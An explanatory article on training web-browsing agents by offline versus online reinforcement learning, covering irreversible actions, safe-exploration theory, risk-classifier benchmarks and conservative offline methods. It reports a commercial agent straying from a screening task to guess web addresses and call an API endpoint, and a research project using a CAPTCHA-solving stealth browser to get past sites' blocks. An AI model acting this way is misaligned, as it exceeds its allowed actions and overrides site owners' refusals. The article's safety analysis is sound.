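# Offline versus online reinforcement learning for web-browsing agents: learning without doing harm on live websites

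## What does it mean to train a web-browsing agent offline or online?

A web-browsing agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by operating a web browser. At each step, it receives a picture or description of the current page and chooses something to click or type, continuing until the task is over. The model is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which attempts at tasks are scored and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent makes those attempts itself during training. In *offline* reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of earlier attempts by people or other agents and takes no new actions until training is over.

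The choice between offline and online training is partly a question of safety, because trial and error on a live website can have effects that nobody can undo. For example, an agent may place an order that a booking site sends to a hotel, or write an email that is delivered to a person.

By December 2026, OpenAI's dots, which are ChatGPT assistants with their own browser, can sign in to websites with a user's saved logins once the user approves. They then stay signed in until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). In the United States, dots can also pay, with a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), but OpenAI expects that users will later delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance (quoted in Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Meta's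 agent Muse can send emails and book travel (Revell, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, 2026), and it too needs a separate approval for each purchase (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

### One task, from the first page to the reward

A user asks an agent to book a refundable double room in Lisbon for the night of 14 March, for at most €150. The agent starts on the home page of a booking site. It receives a screenshot, the page's address, and the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the tree of text boxes, buttons and links from which the browser draws the page. Not every agent gets all of these. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical user interfaces, also lists the accessibility tree, which is a description of the page that browsers supply to screen readers, and text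 that software has read from the screenshot.

The agent can click, type and scroll. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained earlier agents on email and flight-booking pages with only two kinds of action, clicking an element and typing text copied from the instruction. To book the hotel, a competent agent takes about a dozen actions: it types "Lisbon", picks the date, presses "Search", ticks the filter for free cancellation, sorts by price, opens a hotel, chooses a rate, fills in the guest's name and presses "Book". According to Hu and colleagues, attempts at realistic tasks take 50 to 200 steps.

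The agent usually receives a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the task succeeded, and 0 if it failed. Every earlier step receives 0. If the attempt failed because the agent chose a non-refundable rate at step nine, the final 0 does not show which step was the mistake. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder as attempts get longer.

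Someone also has to decide what counts as success. A team that runs the website can look up the reservation in its database and check the night, the price and the cancellation terms. On someone else's site, the team has to rely on what the pages show. It might use a second model, called a *judge model*, to read the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent did the task. Or it might use a simple rule, such as counting the attempt as a success if the address now contains the word "confirmation". That rule would work poorly here because a confirmation page appears for non-refundable rooms too. Hu and colleagues caution that even rewards computed from checkable evidence may be incomplete or open to gaming.

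### The formal model

Researchers model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only some of that state. Hu and colleagues write the process as the tuple M = (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, H).

| Symbol | Name | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|
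| S | hidden states | Everything that determines what happens next: rooms left, the price on the server, the user's login session |
| A | actions | Clicking, typing, scrolling |
| O | observations | The screenshot, page structure and address of the current page |
| T | transition function | The probability of each next state after an action. "Book" normally creates a reservation, but another guest may have just taken the room |
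| Z | observation model | How the hidden state turns into a page. The number of rooms left may appear on it or not |
| R | reward function | 1 for the action that completes a correct booking, 0 otherwise |
| γ | discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards that come later |
| H | horizon | The number of steps an attempt may take, say 30 |

At step t the process is in state sₜ, the agent receives observation oₜ and takes action aₜ, and T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state. The agent never receives sₜ itself, and the latest page doesn't always show enough to act on. For example, the payment page may show a total and a guest name but not the cancellation terms, which appeared two pages earlier, so an agent that used only the current page could not tell whether to press "Book". The *policy*, the rule that picks the next action, therefore uses the whole history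 of the attempt, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). It is written π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given that history, and in a modern agent the language model is the policy. In 2018, Liu and colleagues used a simpler form, π(a | s), which treats the instruction and the current page as the complete state. This loses little on small test pages, but it isn't safe on a hotel site, where too much is out of view.

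The goal of training is a policy with a high *expected return*:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1,

where E stands for the average over the attempts that π would make. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, J(π) is simply the success rate, so a policy that books the right room in 60 attempts out of 100 has J = 0.6. Liu and colleagues scored failures as −1 instead of 0, which turns a success rate p into 2p − 1, here 0.2, and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A γ below 1 favours short attempts. At γ = 0.99, a booking completed with the twelfth action is worth about 0.90 and one completed with the thirtieth about 0.75.

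In this model, an *irreversible action*, such as paying for a non-refundable room, leads to a state that the agent can't reverse without more expense or effort than the user would accept. The usual reward doesn't reflect whether an action can be undone. An attempt that pays for the wrong room scores 0, as does one that runs out of steps on the search page. J(π) therefore treats the two as equally bad unless the reward designer subtracts a penalty for the wasted payment.

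### Learning from recordings and learning from new attempts

A *trajectory* consists of the observations, actions and outcome of one attempt. *Logged data* are a fixed set of past trajectories, and the *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever chose the actions in them, such as a paid annotator or last year's agent. Suppose a team has 1,000 logged hotel bookings, of which 300 are correct and 700 are wrong.

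*Behaviour cloning*, which papers on agents often call supervised fine-tuning, is supervised learning on such data. Training adjusts π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the data. That sum doesn't include reward, so cloning all 1,000 attempts would teach the agent to imitate the 700 failures too. A team would normally discard the failures first.

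Offline reinforcement learning can use the same 1,000 attempts along with their scores, which lets it learn from failures too. If attempts that picked the cheapest rate mostly scored zero, training can make that choice less likely. The aim is a policy with a higher expected return than the behaviour policy had. Hu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in general as maximising a reward that the agent gathers by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning also tries to maximise reward, but it learns from recorded attempts instead of making new ones.

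In online reinforcement learning, the current policy attempts the booking, training updates the policy using the reward, and the updated policy makes the next attempt. If an update makes the agent skip the cancellation filter, its next bookings fail, the scores fall, and training can correct the fault. Offline training has no such check, because the logged data contain attempts made by the behaviour policy. An offline method has to use those attempts to estimate J(π), which is an average over attempts that π would make. How well it can do this depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would take.

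Learning is online when the policy being trained also acts, however rarely training updates it. If the team trains on its logs, lets the new agent make another 1,000 bookings, and then trains on those, the team is already training online, even though it updates the agent only after each batch of 1,000 bookings.

The terms *on-policy* and *off-policy* are easy to confuse with online and offline. On-policy learning updates π only with trajectories that the current π produced. Off-policy learning can also use trajectories from other sources, such as earlier versions of π or human users. Offline reinforcement learning is off-policy, since the current π didn't choose the actions. Online learning can be either, and Liu and colleagues combined the two. From ten demonstrations per task they derived "workflows", loose patterns such as "click on a text box, then enter some text", and a simple exploring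 policy tried actions that fitted a workflow. Attempts that earned +1 went into a *replay buffer*, a store of past attempts. A neural network, which was to be the final policy, then learned from its own new attempts (on-policy) and from the buffer (off-policy). All of this was online learning, because the agents kept acting throughout. Liu and colleagues note that the off-policy updates behaved much like supervised learning, because the buffer held only successes. In practice, then, off-policy learning can be closer to behaviour cloning than the definitions suggest.

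The two regimes are often combined. *Offline-to-online training* begins with logged data and continues with online reinforcement learning. The first stage, often plain behaviour cloning, is a *warm start* that makes the agent competent enough to earn some reward when it begins to act. It can also teach the agent bad habits. When Liu and colleagues cloned their network on ten demonstrations and then trained it online, it tended to press "Submit" too early. It never succeeded on a task with 5 to 12 boxes to tick, while the same network trained with workflows succeeded 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the "Submit" click stuck because it occurs in every demonstration, while the boxes to tick vary. The mistake led only to a failed attempt on their test page, but on a hotel site the equivalent would be pressing "Book" before setting the cancellation filter.

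### Other meanings of "offline"

So far, "offline" has described a way of learning. People who work on web agents also use the word for a kind of website and a kind of test.

An offline website is a copy of a site, or a site built for research, that runs on a team's own machines with no connection to the public original. *Replica website* is the clearer name, and its opposite is a *live website*, a real site in public use. Learning on a replica can still be online, because the agent can interact with the site as it learns.

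An offline benchmark scores an agent by showing it a page from a recording and comparing the action it picks with the recorded one. No website runs, and the next page comes from the recording whatever the agent picks. An agent searching for a room may be marked wrong for sorting by price where the person in the recording set a price filter, even though either action would have led to the room.

These meanings are independent of each other. A team could train an agent entirely by online reinforcement learning on an offline website and report its score on an offline benchmark. A reader who saw only the word "offline" in a summary of that work might wrongly conclude that the agent never learned by trial and error.

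### Where the actions land

For safety during training, then, the learning regime is half of the matter. The other half is which website receives the actions.

| | Actions land on a live website | Actions land on a replica website |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning from logs** | Training sends nothing to the site. People or an earlier agent acted there when they made the recordings. | Training sends nothing to the site. The recorded actions changed only a copy. |
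| **Learning from own actions** | Each attempt reaches real hotels, accounts and payment cards, including the attempts of a policy that is still poor. | Each attempt changes a copy, which the team resets before the next attempt. |

Online learning can harm other people only when the agent acts on the live web. An untrained agent might make hundreds of wrong bookings before it reliably sets the cancellation filter. On a live site, a hotel has to honour or cancel each booking and someone has to dispute the charge, whereas resetting a replica deletes the bookings from its database.

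That is true only while the replica is isolated from live systems. If its booking form sends real emails or its payment page contacts a real card processor, the agent's attempt affects the live web.

Training on logs from a live site harms nobody, but the actions in those logs were real, and collecting them may have done harm. Recording people as they book rooms they want adds no harm, but if an earlier agent gathered the data by trial and error, the risky exploration took place before the offline training began.

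The table also covers only training. After training, an agent from any of its four cells can serve users on live websites, using their logins and money.

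## Why is trial and error on live websites dangerous?

An agent that learns from its own actions has to take some bad ones, because it learns what to avoid from failed attempts. A failed attempt in a computer game wastes a little computing time, but one on a booking site can cost a hotel a night's income. The danger comes from three features of the formal model: the reward arrives late, the page shows only part of the state, and some actions cannot be undone.

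### A harmful step can earn full reward

Suppose an exploring agent trying to book the room in Lisbon clicks "Contact the property" and sends the hotel half a question. It then books the right room and receives a reward of 1. Many training methods apply that final score to every action in the trajectory, so the update makes the stray message slightly more likely. This effect should average out over thousands of attempts, since messaging hotels neither raises nor lowers the success rate. But the reward doesn't penalize the messages, and hotel staff have to read each one.

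Some harm appears only after the attempt has ended. An agent that books a hotel room for the wrong date, notices, and books again for the right date has made two reservations. A judge model that reads the last page finds a correct confirmation and gives a reward of 1. The hotel charges for the unused room weeks later, after training has used the reward.

Longer attempts leave more room for both kinds of mistake. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trained visual web agents online, limited each attempt to 15 steps at first and 30 later.

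### The page hides what a click will do

An agent that learns by trial and error on a live website can do harm because it may not know what an action will do. Clicking "Book now" may open a payment form, or it may immediately charge the user's saved card. If the agent cancels a reservation that looks like a duplicate, it may cancel the booking of a colleague who shares the account. If it overlooks a pre-ticked box further down the page, it may add travel insurance to the order.

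In the formal model, two hidden states, one with a saved card and one without, can produce the same page. If the earlier pages match too, the policy presses the button with the same probability in both states. Through trial and error, the policy can learn only the button's average outcome across the two states, and it does so by sometimes charging the saved card.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, treat this opacity as normal for agents that operate other people's software. They recommend low-risk exploratory actions before consequential ones, which is sensible if the agent can tell which actions are low-risk. Even people can't always tell. When trained annotators labeled the risk of actions on real websites for *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), they sometimes had to carry out an action to discover what it did.

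### Grades of irreversibility

Most clicks on the web are harmless, so it helps to grade actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Grade | What undoing takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A click or two, at no expense and without involving anyone else | Opening a page, ticking a filter, typing into a form without submitting it, putting an item in a basket |
| Costly to reverse | Time, a fee or another person's cooperation | Booking a refundable room, scheduling a test drive, starting a subscription |
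| Irreversible | No way back at acceptable cost | Sending an email, paying for a non-refundable room, deleting an account whose data the site then erases |

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as well as on which button the agent clicks. An agent can easily cancel a refundable booking before the deadline, but not a minute after it. Reversible actions can also do harm when repeated. If an agent books and cancels rooms at the same hotel two hundred times, each booking is undone, but the hotel may have turned away real guests in the meantime.

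Those guests never agreed to take part. A user who lends an agent a credit card has at least accepted some risk to the card, but the hotel, the person who receives a stray email and the seller whose product gets a mistaken review have accepted none.

Online reinforcement learning usually relies on a reset after each attempt, but a team training an agent on a live website can reset only its own computers. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies a whole running desktop, lets an agent work in the copy and rolls it back if the work goes wrong. The system can restore files, browser tabs and open programs, but it cannot undo sent messages or submitted forms. Huang and colleagues list control over such external effects as a separate requirement.

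An agent can break a site's rules just by visiting it, because many sites forbid automated access in their terms of use. They enforce this with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. For its tests on live sites, *OpenWebRL* used a commercial "stealth" browser service that solves CAPTCHAs to reduce failures from blocking. This keeps an experiment running, but it also overrides the site owner's refusal. Blocking also damages training, because once a site has banned an account, every later attempt scores 0 however good the policy is. If the account belongs to a user, the ban may outlast the experiment.

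### How rare mistakes add up

*OpenWebRL* collected about 54,000 trajectories during online training. Suppose that a project of that size ran on live websites with ten actions per attempt, and that each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an irreversible mistake. The expected number of accidents would be

54,000 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 54.

The ten actions per attempt and the accident rate are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of *OpenWebRL* or any other system. At the same rate, a single attempt by a released agent carries an accident risk of 1 − (0.9999)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A user might reasonably accept that risk for one hotel booking, but the team that trains the agent has to consider the risk across all 54,000 attempts.

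The accident rate would have to fall below 1 in 540,000 actions for the expected number of accidents to be less than one. Even at one in a million, the project would have a 42% chance of at least one accident, if accidents were independent.

If users gave the finished agent 54,000 tasks and its error rate stayed the same, they should expect 54 accidents, as many as in training. But the rate is likely to be higher in training, where the policy is still poor and deliberately tries unlikely actions. Accidents in training may also come in clusters, since a bad update can give the agent a habit that it repeats until further training corrects it. After release, each accident at least happens during a task that somebody wanted done.

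### What theory can guarantee

Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that exploration algorithms with strong guarantees tend to require an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. A robot helicopter that can crash while learning to fly is not in such an environment, and neither is an agent on a website where clicking "Pay" makes a purchase it can't undo.

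Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a constraint on the exploring policy. Let s₀ be a home state, such as "no booking made, no money spent", and let T be the step at which someone calls the agent back. The exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

E[ P(πᵣ reaches s₀ from s_T) ] ≥ δ.

E averages over the states the agent might be in when someone recalls it, and over the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. With δ = 0.99, a recalled agent has a 99% chance of getting home.

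A single return policy has to work despite all of that uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows that guests can cancel in only one of two ways, on the website or by telephone, but doesn't know which, and that trying the wrong one first uses up the time before the deadline. The booking is unsafe even though it can certainly be cancelled, because the agent doesn't know which method works. The definition also applies safety to whole policies instead of single actions. Booking a refundable room can be safe under a policy that cancels in time and unsafe under one that moves on to looking at flights without cancelling.

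Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although the resulting agent may explore less than it safely could. In simulation, the agent explored grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, and the experiments included a map of Martian terrain. The guarantee holds relative to the agent's starting beliefs about what each action might do, and it assumes that the agent can observe the full state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reaches similar guarantees with less computation, but only in deterministic environments and only from a starting set of states known to be safe. It's hard to see where a team would get either the starting beliefs or the set of safe states for the public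 web.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a cleverer way of exploring can't avoid the traps without that knowledge if the agent must be *asymptotically optimal*. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its performance eventually approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. The standard is demanding because it covers every such environment, but it is lenient about traps, since an agent stuck in one can meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

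The theorem concerns a world without resets. It also assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself. On the web, the event might be emptying the user's bank account.

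The proof starts with an agent that has tried some sequence of actions a limited number of times and then stopped. Everything it has observed is consistent with an environment in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every environment can't ignore that possibility, so it has to keep trying. If each try has at least a probability ε of causing disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this chance is below 1% after 50,000 tries.

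The theorem means that no agent can be guaranteed both to find the best behaviour in any environment and to stay safe in a dangerous one. It doesn't imply that training a real web agent will end in disaster, because real agents aren't guaranteed to find the best behaviour. They start from a language model that can already predict fairly well what "Delete account" does, they train for a limited time, and they can leave many buttons unpressed.

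### Learning which actions have no way back

An agent could also try to learn which actions are irreversible and avoid those. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to s within K steps:

φ_K(s, a) = sup_π P_π( s occurs again within K steps | the agent took a in s ).

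Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate whether an action can be reversed from the order of events. A classifier receives two observations from one trajectory and predicts which came first. If the message "Your account no longer exists" appears after the account page but never before it, the step between them is probably irreversible. An agent can use the estimate to penalize hard-to-reverse actions, so that it takes them only when the reward outweighs the penalty, or to reject such actions and make the policy choose again. In synthetic tasks, they obtained policies that never failed.

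The method's guarantee is weak for websites. A low estimate means that an action is hard to reverse for the policy that produced the data. We can conclude that no policy could reverse it within K steps only if the data-producing policy gives every action at least some probability ρ > 0 in every state and the estimate is below ρᴷ/2. If a page has 100 possible actions and the policy picks at random one time in ten, ρ is 0.001. For K = 3, the estimate would then have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a classifier trained on web pages is unlikely to be that precise.

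Guests rarely cancel hotel bookings, so a classifier trained on their trajectories could easily mistake a refundable booking for an irreversible one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier compares only observations close together in time, so it misses slower ways to reverse an action, and that its single cut-off needs retuning for each environment. The method also cannot learn from events missing from the data, so somebody has to delete an account, or something similar enough, before it can learn that deleting an account is final.

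### Asking someone who knows

An agent can ask a person who already knows what a button does instead of clicking it to find out. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, an agent that uses a reversibility classifier to check whether it has already entered an irreversible state. Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to them, if the mentor can be trusted to explore safely.

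*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a single step where catastrophe is certain makes the whole score zero. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that advice that was right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two.

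Even so, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding disaster to earning reward without resets. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know in advance which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help. With a mentor and local generalisation, the average reward shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help both tend to zero.

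They may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on requests for help over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For the 540,000 actions in the accident calculation and a page that ten numbers could describe, the bound is roughly 300,000 requests, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely better than asking at every step when n is large, and suggest that starting with some offline data could improve it significantly.

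They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Both assumptions are hard to meet on websites. For example, the pages for two hotel rates may differ only in the words "free cancellation" and "non-refundable", and the similarity measure has to treat them as very different.

### How well models recognise a risky click

An agent that asks for help selectively, or a second model that supervises it, has to recognise a dangerous action before it happens. *WebGuard* is a dataset for training and testing that ability. It sorts actions into three levels:

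- **SAFE** actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- **LOW** actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
- **HIGH** actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risk. Examples are posting the review, scheduling a test drive and sending an email.

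HIGH therefore covers both the costly and the irreversible grades in the earlier table. The dataset has 4,939 actions from 193 websites in 22 domains, although the published counts for the three levels add up to 4,956. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and three reviewers then checked the labels.

Zheng and colleagues gave models a page, a proposed action and the level definitions, and asked them to classify the action. Without special training, no model averaged 60% accuracy. Their *recall* on HIGH actions, the share of truly HIGH actions that a model labels HIGH, is more worrying. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, it ranged from 26% to 51%, depending on the kind of test site and on whether the model read text or a screenshot. The paper's summary reports recall below 60% for frontier models, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 64% to 80%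 in one of its two input formats. In that format it recognised at most 22% of LOW actions, so it is of little use for letting an agent proceed with harmless work.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The effect of training is more informative. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its overall accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall on HIGH actions rose from 20% to 76%.

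| Test actions | Accuracy before → after training | HIGH recall before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| New actions on sites used in training | 39% → 87% | 20% → 83% |
| New sites in familiar domains | 43% → 88% | 21% → 90% |
| Rarely visited sites | 27% → 85% | 14% → 86% |
| Social and entertainment sites, absent from training | 38% → 75% | 22% → 67% |

After training, performance is weakest on types of website that were not in the training data. An agent exploring the open web would encounter such sites all the time.

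If all 54 accidents in the earlier calculation were HIGH actions, and somebody stopped each one that the trained model flagged, about 13 would still happen, because the model's recall is 76%. On unfamiliar kinds of site, about 18 would. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall unacceptable for payments and legal commitments, because the model would miss one risky action in 20.

The models also raised false alarms. They tended to label a "Checkout" button HIGH when it only opened the next page, and to treat each middle step of a passport application as if it submitted the application. A filter that blocks "Checkout" during training prevents the agent from learning how to check out.

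### An agent astray on a journal's website

*Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes a commercial agent going wrong in a test where it could do no damage. The researchers wanted an agent to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research* by checking that each was a PDF in the right format, that the author list matched, and that the authors had answered three questions. One candidate was the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser. The job required a login with permission to reject papers, so the researchers were reluctant to run Comet on the live site and tested it on a local copy with five sample papers.

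In three runs, Comet judged every paper correctly once, scored 60% once, and once had trouble opening a PDF and never finished. In that last run, it visited made-up web addresses six times, reaching an error page each time, and tried to call an API endpoint, an address through which programs send commands to a site. Nothing happened, but with a reviewer's login, a guessed address that worked might have deleted or rejected somebody's paper.

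This near miss involved a finished product on a replica website, and three runs are far too few to give an accident rate. Michelson and colleagues explain why such rates are hard to obtain. One task can involve hundreds of small interactions, and confirming that none of them caused a harmful change takes very detailed monitoring. Any count of accidents from live training would probably be too low, because some would go unnoticed.

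### If the tasks only look things up

Teams that train on live sites can reasonably reply that many tasks only require the agent to find something, such as a price, an opening time or a product that meets certain conditions. Doing these tasks correctly never involves paying for or sending anything. If the browser also has no login, saved card or email account, the accident rate could be far below 1 in 10,000. At one in a million, the expected number of accidents falls from 54 to about half of one. For look-up tasks in a logged-out browser, the danger from any single click is probably small.

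But the task restricts only what a correct attempt does, and an agent in training makes many incorrect ones. Comet invented addresses, although its assignment was only to read and assess papers. Even without a login, an agent that strays from its task can reserve a restaurant table or request a call from a salesperson, because some forms ask only for a name and a telephone number. Michelson and colleagues also warn that repeated requests for pages that don't exist can overload a server, even if no single request changes anything.

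An agent that practices without bookings, emails or payments also doesn't learn to recheck details such as the date, price and cancellation terms before an irreversible action. Its first real booking would then be on a user's account, with the user's card.

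## How can an agent learn from recorded interactions without acting?

An agent can learn from logs by copying the recorded actions, or by estimating how much each action helped and favouring the helpful ones. In the formulas below, D is the logged data, E_D is an average over the recorded steps, and π_θ is a policy whose network has weights θ. The policy's input at a step is s, which consists of the task, the current page and the history of the attempt.

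### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning minimises the loss

L_BC(θ) = −E_D[ log π_θ(a | s) ].

A step contributes 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives the recorded click a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

A language model acts by writing a short text, such as a click command with coordinates, and many datasets put reasoning before that text. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Libra* that training on long reasoning made a model worse at locating the right spot on the screen. They give extra weight in the loss to the words that specify the action, and they leave the reasoning out of part of their data.

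Which steps the agent copies also matters. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 steps from 52,000 recorded ones, choosing those that were relevant to the task and different from one another. They also trimmed each page to the part around the element that the recorded action used. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on replica websites that the recordings didn't come from. The model succeeded on 5.5% of tasks without training, 10.9% after copying all 52,000 steps, and 14.5% after copying the selected ones. Copying a random 10,000 steps, with pages trimmed in the same way, gave 9.1%, so the selection itself helped. Selection also reduced training time from 136 hours to 12.

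When the logs include failures, *filtered behaviour cloning* copies only the successes:

L_filtered(θ) = −E_D[ y · log π_θ(a | s) ],

where y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is crude in both directions. An attempt with eleven good steps and one wrong rate contributes nothing, while a successful attempt that sent the hotel a stray message teaches the agent to send stray messages.

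*Advantage-weighted regression* weights individual steps instead. It needs two estimates. The value V(s) is the expected return from s onwards, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then carries on as usual. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage* of a over the usual choice. The loss is

L_AWR(θ) = −E_D[ exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π_θ(a | s) ].

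With β = 0.5, a step with an advantage of +0.3 gets a weight of 1.8, and one with an advantage of −0.3 gets 0.55. Ticking the cancellation filter can now get a high weight even in a booking that later failed. As β grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes behaviour cloning. At any β, the method only reweights recorded actions, so it can't teach the agent an action that isn't in the data.

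### Q-learning and the button nobody pressed

The simplest way to estimate Q(s, a) is to use the final scores of the attempts that took action a in state s. These estimates, called *Monte Carlo* values, are noisy because a good click gets a score of 0 if the agent makes a mistake ten steps later.

*Temporal-difference* learning values each action by the estimated value of the next page instead of the final score. Suppose one recorded agent finds the right room quickly but gives up on the checkout page, while another wanders for 25 steps, reaches the same checkout page and books the room. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the final score, assigns the first agent's search a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning assigns it the value of the checkout page, which is high because the second agent booked the room from there. The trained policy can then combine the first agent's search with the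 second agent's checkout, although no recorded attempt contains both.

Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. From each recorded step, it takes the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′, and minimises

L_Q = E_D[ ( r + γ · max_a′ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )² ].

Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function, which keeps the target from moving at every update. The maximum runs over all actions available on the next page, including those that nobody took in the logs.

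Suppose the checkout page for the Lisbon room has three buttons, and the logs contain 100 visits to it.

| Button | Recorded presses | Successful attempts | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" | 70 | 42 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Back to rates" | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Pay now and save 10%" | 0 | – | 0 | 0.9 |

The third button makes the booking non-refundable, which breaks the user's instructions. The people who made the recordings knew this and never pressed it. The network still produces a number for it, perhaps a high one because "Pay now" ended many successful bookings on other sites. With γ = 1, the target for the previous click, "Continue to checkout", is

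0 + max(0.6, 0.5, 0.9) = 0.9,

when it should be 0.6. Further updates carry the error back to earlier pages, and the finished policy presses "Pay now". Offline training never tests the guess, so nothing corrects it until the agent is spending a user's money.

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one whose value is overestimated. If a page had 20 untested buttons, and each had an independent 10% chance of an estimate above 0.6, there would be an 88% chance that at least one estimate exceeded 0.6. Hu and colleagues treat this overestimation as the fundamental difficulty of offline reinforcement learning.

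### Lowering the guess, or never using it

*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty to the Q-learning loss:

L_CQL = L_Q + α · E_D[ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The sum covers every action on the page, and the largest Q-values dominate its logarithm. Minimising the penalty lowers high values in general and raises the values of recorded actions. On the checkout page, the downward push on each action is proportional to exp Q, with shares of 0.31 for "Book", 0.28 for "Back to rates" and 0.41 for "Pay now". The upward push is proportional to how often each button was pressed in the recordings, with shares of 0.70, 0.30 and 0. The net effect is +0.39 for "Book", +0.02 for "Back to rates" and −0.41 for "Pay now".

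The recorded outcomes keep pulling the value of "Book" back towards 0.6. No recorded outcomes raise the value of "Pay now", so it falls below the other values if α is large enough. The method would lower it just as much if "Pay now" were an excellent choice that nobody had tried.

*Implicit Q-learning* avoids the guess altogether. It fits V(s) to the values of recorded actions only, then uses V in place of the maximum:

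L_V = E_D[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u² ], where u = Q̄(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = E_D[ ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a) )² ].

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when V is above the action's value and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value over the recorded presses, here 0.57. With τ = 0.8, the loss weights errors four times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high, and V rises to 0.59. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.6, the value of the best button that somebody pressed. Neither loss uses the estimate for "Pay now".

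The trained network assigns a value to clicking "Pay now" even if that click never appears in the recordings, so the final policy has to stay close to the recorded actions. Advantage-weighted regression can keep it close, as can limiting its choice to a few sensible candidates.

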